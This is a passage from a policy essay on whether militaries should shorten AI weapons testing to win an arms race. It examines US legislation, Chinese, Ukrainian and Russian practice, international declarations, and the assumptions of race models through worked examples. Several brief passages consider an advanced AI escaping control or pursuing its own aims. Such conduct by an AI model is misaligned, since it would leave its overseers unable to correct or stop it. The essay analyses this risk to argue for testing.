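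Putting the tests into law would matter mainly because the Barrier Removal Board can waive department policies but not statutes. A manager who wanted to skip a test could no longer ask the board for a waiver. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful for studying rare faults because they happen more often than accidents. Civil aviation learned much of what it knows about safety from such reports. A military repository could let investigators compare fully tested weapons with those that got waivers, if units report honestly and the records show which tests each weapon had.

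Other proposals deal with commercial models. A bipartisan Senate bill would create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, as Vincent (2026) reported in October in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The committee versions of the previous year's defence act had already called for teams to manage and assess AI models, according to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

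None of the new rules on autonomous weapons is law yet. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) reports that the full House had passed its defence bill by mid-October, when the Senate still had only its committee's version. The two chambers released separate versions again on 8 December, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports continuing disagreements. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on regional test centres, deputy directors for the test office and public access to that office's annual reports. Another section revises an alternative route through testing for selected programmes. Depending on its terms, such a route could spare programmes duplicate work or let them avoid difficult tests.

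### China

China publishes no equivalent of Directive 3000.09 or of the American test office's reports. The best public evidence comes from articles by Chinese officers and defence researchers in their own journals. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviews 59 such articles published between 2017 and 2022. Many of the writers doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for combat. They worried about poor data, systems that an enemy could deceive, and China's ability to test and evaluate what it was building.

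Realistic testing is especially hard for China because its forces have not fought a major war since 1979 and have little combat data of their own. Exercises and simulations can supply some data, but their designers have to guess how a real enemy would behave.

These articles are some evidence that Chinese officers care about reliability. In his June order, Trump asserts that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but he gives no evidence. The articles are weak evidence about practice, however, because officers may write about a problem to get money to solve it, and commanders may field a system despite their doubts. The articles are also at least four years old. Public sources do not show how long China tests a drone swarm before fielding it.

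### Ukraine and Russia

In Ukraine, much of the testing takes place in combat. Drone units report faults directly to manufacturers, which may change the design within days or weeks. In July 2025 Brave1, a government body that supports defence technology, began inviting foreign companies to send weapons for trials at the front. Ukrainian troops use each weapon and report its performance to the manufacturer.

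Combat tests can reveal a large improvement in a drone's hit rate within a few dozen flights. The analyst Kateryna Bondar reported in 2025 that drones that steer themselves over the last stretch of their flight hit their targets about 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for drones that a pilot steers all the way. Jamming often cuts the pilot's radio link near the target, but a self-steering drone can keep going without it. Withholding these drones for a long test programme would have led to more Ukrainian deaths.

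Combat also reveals flaws in weapons that did well elsewhere. Ukrainian troops stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 after some crashed or missed their targets, the Wall Street Journal reported. But other kinds of error are hard to measure at the front. An operator usually sees on a screen when a drone misses, but nobody may learn that it hit a civilian vehicle out of the operator's view. These trials also took place in one war, in which most targets near the front are military, and the same software might perform much worse in a city.

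Russia also improves its drones in combat, which outsiders know mainly from wreckage and Ukrainian intelligence. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could find and select targets with AI. Wreckage can show which computer a drone carried, but not what tests its developers ran, how often it chose the wrong target, or whether anyone recorded those errors.

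### International commitments

The most specific international promise on testing is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States wrote and launched in 2023. Under it, states should subject military AI to "appropriate and rigorous testing" within well-defined uses and throughout its life. For systems that keep learning, they should also ensure that critical safety features have not deteriorated. Almost 60 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration is not legally binding, and no one inspects whether a state's tests are rigorous.

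The other main effort is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Support has fallen since the first summit.

| REAIM summit | States that supported the final document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 present | No | No |

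The documents differ, so a state that supported one but not another has not necessarily changed its mind about testing. The 2023 text was a short call to action, while the one from A Coruña, Spain, listed 20 principles, including risk assessment, robust testing and human responsibility for AI weapons. Even so, the two countries with the most advanced AI both declined to sign the A Coruña document, which was non-binding and included robust testing. The United States declined less than a month after Hegseth's memorandum.

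At the A Coruña summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. The dilemma is hard to resolve with promises to test, because a state cannot see whether its rivals have kept them. Hours spent testing a drone's software cannot be counted from satellite images, as missile silos can.

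## Which assumptions of the race models hold for armed forces

Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 treats military AI as a race that the faster side wins. The race models support that view only under certain assumptions, such as that one side wins outright and that testing does nothing but take time. Researchers mostly had companies or a single decisive invention in mind when they chose these assumptions, and some of them fit armed forces poorly.

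### There is a finish line and one winner

The one-shot models assume that whoever builds the technology first takes the prize. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, with uses throughout an economy and an army, rather than a weapon like a missile or a tank. Countries that industrialised early did gain a lot. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per head, while Russia's grew by 7 percent. But these gains came gradually, with no single moment of victory, as Britain and Germany put machines to work across their whole economies.

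Scharre's objection to the phrase "arms race" is mainly about money. Bloomberg Government found that AI research made up $5 billion of the American defence budget for 2020, or about 0.7 percent. This argument is weaker now because, according to the Brennan Center, the defence budget for 2026 rose by more than 13 percent to $1 trillion, and Wallace associated arms races with rises above 10 percent a year. But one year's rise is not enough to establish an arms race, most of the money does not go to AI, and Wallace's definition also requires a rival's spending to surge.

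In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Scharre describes the military competition as a race to adopt AI. He says that even a one-year lead for the top American laboratories over the Chinese ones would mean little when the US military is five or ten years behind the commercial frontier. In earlier military revolutions, the side that worked out how to use a tank or an aeroplane did better than the side that had one first. Saving a few weeks on testing matters little in a contest that lasts years.

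A leader's advances also spread to its rivals. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model released in September 2024 that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI kept its method secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model of the same kind four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy. Military AI involves both kinds of lead, since a rival may copy a drone's software quickly but still need years to build the factories.

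Arbel and Tokson conclude that a state could win for good only by using a temporary lead to conquer or permanently disable its rival. Some people who take the race seriously would agree, but reply that a short lead might be enough. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or stop every incoming missile, leaving a nuclear power unable to retaliate. If AI also speeds up its own improvement, a small lead could grow into a decisive one before the rival catches up.

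The dispute therefore depends on whether both sides can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If they can, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world. It might win more proxy wars, because a threat to start a nuclear war over somebody else's territory is not credible. If the United States came second, it could still defend its own soil but might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, which would be a real loss but well short of subjugation.

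The political scientist James Fearon expects deterrence to survive. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he notes that nuclear weapons protect North Korea from invasion even though its economy is tiny. A country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small warheads across the border, as criminals smuggle drugs. A disarming strike also needs an enormous number of things to go right on the first attempt, which nobody can rehearse. That is a reason not to rush, because a state that had skipped its tests would be relying on an unproven system for an attack that has to work the first time.

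The race to field ordinary military AI has no finish line. A race to superintelligence might have one, and it would offer the largest prize, but shortcuts in testing would also be most dangerous there. Arbel and Tokson object that deploying a superintelligent system before anyone can control it would be "collective suicide".

States can race for an advantage that does not exist if they believe it does. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces an all-out race to the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) warns that if leaders decide that masses of cheap autonomous weapons win wars, they will feel pressure to out-produce their rivals. That would resemble a traditional arms race, and factory capacity would matter more than early release.

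### Testing only costs speed

In the basic models, a side that skips a test gets the same system sooner, but with more danger. A weapon that hasn't been tested properly may also fail to work. Hegseth has said that he now treats barriers in test and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, but skipping tests also creates an operational risk if the weapon then breaks down in battle.

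Reliability changes the opening example, in which a builder either fields early or tests first. Suppose an untested weapon works 60 percent of the time and a tested one 90 percent. At e = 1, a weapon that fails is worth nothing, because the rival then gets the advantage.

| Choice | Chance of being first | Reliability | Safety | Value at e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field early | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
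| Test first | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

When reliability was left out of the calculation, the shortcut was the better choice at e = 1, by 0.480 to 0.428. With reliability included, it is clearly worse, even for a commander who regards defeat as a catastrophe and doesn't care about outsiders. The untested weapon would have to work at least 80 percent of the time for the shortcut to be worthwhile.

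War can reverse this result. The shortcut is again the better choice if testing would cut the chance of being first to below about 0.34, because the enemy is about to attack or to field its own weapon. It is also the better choice if the enemy adapts so fast that the tested weapon's reliability drops below about 67 percent by the time it arrives. In Ukraine, Russia learned within weeks to jam satellite-guided shells, which lost far more reliability than that.

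Cheap weapons can also make fielding early better than testing first, because a force can send several at once. If three untested drones fly at each target, at least one works 94 percent of the time, and the values become 0.45 for fielding early and 0.43 for testing first. Two drones per target are not enough to change the result. The calculation assumes that the drones fail independently and that the extra ones add no danger. If one jamming signal stops all three, sending three is no better than sending one. If each drone brings its own risk of disaster, testing first is better again, by about 0.39 to 0.29.

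Ukraine offers evidence for both sides. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* discusses how Ukrainian forces reached a hit rate above 80 percent with cheap precision weapons that they improved in combat. But Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, describes units that chose dependable drones over more autonomous ones, connecting them to their pilots by fibre-optic cable because jammers can't cut the link. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, also reports that the best object-recognition software performs about 30 percent worse on drones' small onboard computers than in the laboratory, which makes laboratory scores a poor substitute for field tests.

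Speed within a battle affects how reliable a system is. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, asked in 2016 what the United States should do if a rival's machines made worse decisions than American soldiers, but faster. When a missile is seconds away, a correct decision that comes too late is useless. A test has to measure whether the system is right in time, and in such cases the faster system may be the more reliable one.

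Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The New Iron Triangle* describes speed, capability and reliability as three competing goals, and argues that the Pentagon has given up reliability. This may be a fair criticism of the Pentagon's priorities, but a weapon that often fails is also less capable. For expensive weapons in peacetime, the assumption that testing only slows fielding is wrong, and even a selfish commander who recognizes this has a reason to test. The assumption is closest to the truth for cheap drones in a war, where much of the testing happens in combat.

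### Everyone shares the harm

The models with a shared disaster fit some military accidents and not others.

| Kind of harm | Who bears most of it | Nearest assumption in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly fire | The force that cut the tests, and its allies | Private risk |
| Civilian deaths | People near the fighting | Harm to outsiders |
| Unintended escalation | Both rivals, then other countries | Shared risk |
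| Loss of control over an advanced AI | Potentially everyone | Shared risk |

Armed forces have a strong reason to test weapons, since friendly fire kills their own people. Even so, they accept considerable risk to their own side. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* puts accidents at nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. Scharre attributes this tolerance to officers seeing such losses as a tragic but unavoidable part of preparing for war. They might view a new weapon's early accidents in the same way.

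Civilians bear the second kind of harm and have no say in how long the testing lasts. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the recent war on Iran, and Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) describes how they used AI to help prioritize targets and plan strikes. If one in a hundred of those targets were wrong and nobody noticed, there would be 130 mistaken strikes. A test that counts only hits on the chosen target would also miss Scharre's case of a weapon that correctly identifies an enemy tank but ignores the hospital beside it.

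AI could also spare civilians. Scharre thinks this is the strongest argument in its favour, because precision-guided bombs already let forces destroy a factory without flattening the city. But a force gets that benefit only if it wants to avoid civilian deaths and tests its AI for that.

Unintended escalation harms both rivals. If an autonomous boat rammed a Chinese vessel near Taiwan, Chinese commanders would not know whether an American had ordered it. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, writing in the same Perry World House collection as Fearon, fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the 2010 stock market "flash crash". Exchanges can now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, but no similar mechanism can halt a war.

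Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he knows of no war that began purely by accident, and he doubts that a collision between drones would start one unless leaders were looking for an excuse. The historical record is somewhat reassuring, but all of it comes from forces in which people made the decisions. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of five incoming American missiles and judged it false, partly because a real attack would have used far more. An automated system might have treated the warning as real.

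Loss of control fits the shared-risk models best. Brundage argues that neither the United States nor China has any interest in the other losing control of its AI, which gives each a reason to help make the other's systems safe. Friendly fire gives them little reason to help, because each side would welcome the other's accidents.

The assumption therefore holds for the worst accidents but not for the most common ones. Without outside rules, an armed force will probably test most carefully for faults that kill its own soldiers, so such rules are most useful for the other three kinds.

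### Rivals can see each other's progress

Several models assume that each side knows how much progress the other has made. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* gives reasons to doubt this for armed forces. Two drones may look identical even though only one has software that lets it choose its own targets. The software changes so fast that an accurate estimate is soon out of date. AI also has uses in every part of a force, so a rival hardly knows where to look. And there have been few wars that show what AI can do.

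A state that cannot observe a rival's AI capabilities has to guess at them, and Brundage expects intense competition to encourage worst-case guesses. States have made such guesses even about missiles, which are much easier to count. In the late 1950s, American politicians feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, until satellite photographs showed that the United States was ahead. Scharre suspects that when the difference lies in algorithms, two countries might learn whose drone swarm is better only by fighting.

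Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take fewer risks when they know nothing about each other's capability. This result assumes that teams judge the odds fairly. Worst-case guessing undermines it, because a general staff that prepares for the worst will assume that its rival is close behind or already ahead. In Armstrong's model with public information, a leader that wrongly believed it had no lead would take no precautions.

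Governments can roughly estimate each other's total computing power, because advanced chips come from a handful of suppliers and large data centres use a great deal of electricity. Hackers and spies also steal secrets. Military capability is harder to judge, because a data centre can serve a hospital or an air force. Rivals can see hardly any of each other's testing, since the time spent testing software can't be inferred from the size of a data centre.

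This makes it hard for two armed forces to hold back in response to each other, as firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's models. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* suggests that states publish how they test weapons without revealing technical details, much as the United States describes its legal reviews of weapons in general terms. This would not prove that a state follows its own procedures, but it could give a suspicious rival some reason to think that it will not fall behind by testing first.

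### A state decides as one

In the models, each state is a single decision-maker that weighs victory against disaster. In practice, the decision passes through many people who want different things.

The military services adopt the same technology at different speeds. Scharre describes how Air Force drone crews wear flight suits and call themselves pilots, because flying is central to the service's identity. The Army calls its crews operators and was quicker to let drones take off and land by themselves, although the same company built both services' aircraft.

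Commanders often resist weapons they do not trust. Scharre hears healthy scepticism about AI from senior American and Chinese officers. He still worries that the Chinese military might accept a drone with a high failure rate, either because it feels behind or because Xi Jinping has ordered the drone into service. Such an order would override the doubts of the people who know the weapon.

Contractors tend to push for speed. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, blames excessive regulation and bureaucracy for what he sees as the West's loss of deterrence against China. He may be right, but his company sells AI to the Pentagon and would gain from faster purchases. Managers will soon compete with each other too, because the Department of War memorandum orders the AI office to rank a long list of projects by speed and impact every month. A manager may therefore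 cut a test to overtake a colleague, regardless of what China does.

The time saved by shortening tests depends on what else delays adoption. The former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz argues that the speed of adoption depends on money and on how much an organisation must change to use a new technology. Steckler applies this idea to autonomous drones and finds eight kinds of barrier, including testing, industrial limits, culture and the difficulty of fitting new tools into existing units. Organisational change can take years; the Army began work on a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on a final version in June 2025. If a weapon takes five years to reach ordinary units, halving a six-month test shortens the wait by 5 percent. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) also attributes the American problem to institutions rather than technology.

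Testing can seriously delay fielding, however. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) lists long testing cycles, disputes between services and slow changes in doctrine as reasons laser-guided bombs stayed in niche roles for years after they became workable. Software spreads much faster than aircraft. An official told reporters that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and then to 5,000 after Anthropic's model Claude was added. A month of tests may be most of the delay in fielding a new model that needs no factory and little training.

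Steckler warns that deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing could slow the adoption of AI, because troops will not rely on tools they distrust. He wants the department to keep its tests and modernise them. He expects that a total war against an equal opponent would remove most barriers to adoption, but not the technical and industrial ones.

A slow bureaucracy can still produce a weapon prematurely. The F-35 took 25 years from first idea to first deployment, yet the Pentagon began producing it before the first test flight. War on the Rocks describes a similar mismatch in President Trump's order of June 2026, which calls for both speed and assurance but designates no office or funding for the assurance. Two existing offices could do this work in theory, but neither is in a position to.

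Treating a state as one player therefore overstates how much a shortcut improves its chance of being first, at least for weapons that need factories and training. It also leaves out reasons for cutting tests, such as a budget or a ranking, that would remain if the rival disappeared.

### The safety level is a known choice

Armstrong's model assumes that a team can set its safety level directly, which was far from true of the V-22. Nobody at the Pentagon foresaw that developing the aircraft would kill 30 people and chose to go ahead anyway. Scharre observes that engineers test a new machine because they don't know how dangerous it is. An organisation under pressure can also persuade itself that a machine is safer than it is, and some researchers blame such optimism for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

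Learning systems make the estimate harder because nobody can list all the conditions in which they will operate. A 2019 RAND study found that the Pentagon's testing was "nowhere close" to ensuring the safety and performance of AI. METR's doubts about Anthropic's tests in October 2026 suggest that even the companies that build the models still have this problem.

A small error about safety can reverse the decision. In the opening example, without reliability, fielding early at e = 1 is right only if the untested system's safety is above about 0.71, and the builder believes it is 0.80. Testers would need well over 100 realistic trials to tell those two numbers apart with reasonable confidence, which is impossible for a weapon's effect on a nuclear crisis. Even where such trials are possible, a force has to do a lot of testing before it can know that it may safely skip the rest.

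This assumption fails more completely than any of the others, which strengthens the case for testing. Testing makes a system safer, and commanders also use the results to decide whether to field it at all. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* discusses a compromise called graded autonomy, in which a weapon starts with a few low-risk tasks and gets more freedom as evidence accumulates, much as a hospital gives a new doctor more responsibility over time. Troops get something useful early, and the force does not have to guess at the outset how safe the whole system is.

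### When slowness is the greater risk

Hegseth claims that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", a comparison that in principle has an answer. RAND models the race to artificial general intelligence as a similar trade-off between the perceived gain from being first and the perceived risks.

In the example with reliability, suppose that if a weapon fails, the rival's weapon, which has a safety level of 0.80, gets its turn. If the tested weapon works 90 percent of the time and the untested one 60 percent, the force has a working weapon first in 36 percent of cases if it fields early and 40.5 percent if it tests. Fielding early also raises the chance of disaster from 14 to 20 percent. Because both outcomes are worse, no level of enmity can make the claim true.

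If the untested weapon is more reliable than that, whether to field it early depends on enmity. The race models cap enmity at 1, where defeat is as bad as a disaster. In war it can be much higher, because losing a war is far worse than losing a patrol to friendly fire. The table shows how high enmity must be for early fielding to be the better choice. The last two columns include the losses a disaster would cause outsiders.

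| Reliability of the untested weapon | Counting only the force's own loss | Outsiders lose as much again | Outsiders lose nine times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (same as tested) | 0.56 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 70% | 5.1 | 10 | 51 |
| 60% | Never | Never | Never |

These thresholds come from invented odds, and they would be lower if they counted what allies would lose from a defeat. They still show where the claim is plausible. A Ukrainian unit under attack, with a cheap drone that works nearly as well before formal testing as after it, is at the top left of the table. Its enmity is far above 0.56 and a failure would mainly mean losing one drone, so slowness is the greater risk for that unit.

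The prize for being first is smaller in peacetime, because a lead helps only if fighting starts before the rival catches up. If the chance of war is 2 percent a year and a lead lasts six months, being first matters in about one case in a hundred, and defeat would have to be 56 times as bad as the disaster even in the most favourable cell of the table. A weapon stored until war also causes few accidents, so this argument applies mainly to systems that forces use every day, such as patrol boats near a rival's ships or software that assesses threats. A lead would be worth more than this calculation implies if it also deterred an attack.

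If a highly capable AI might escape control, defeat can hardly be worse than the disaster, so enmity (the harm of defeat relative to the harm of disaster) is at most about 1. A government that counts only its own loss could still prefer speed if its untested system worked almost as well as a tested one. But if the disaster would do at least as much harm abroad, and the government gives that harm equal weight, the enmity needed to justify speed rises above 1, so speed is not justified. The exception is a rival so reckless that its system would be much more dangerous, but a government that cannot see the rival's testing has little basis for assuming that.

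The prize for winning the race may also be smaller than it looks. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the belief that a country becomes more secure by being first without safety rules. It argues that unrestrained development also brings new kinds of cyberattack and, later, systems that nobody fully controls. If that is right, winning this way would also expose the winner to new dangers.

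"Imperfect alignment" can mean anything from a drone that sometimes misses to an AI that pursues its own aims. Hegseth's claim is reasonable for the drone in wartime but very hard to defend for the AI. The memorandum still applies it to the whole department, as if the department were always at war.
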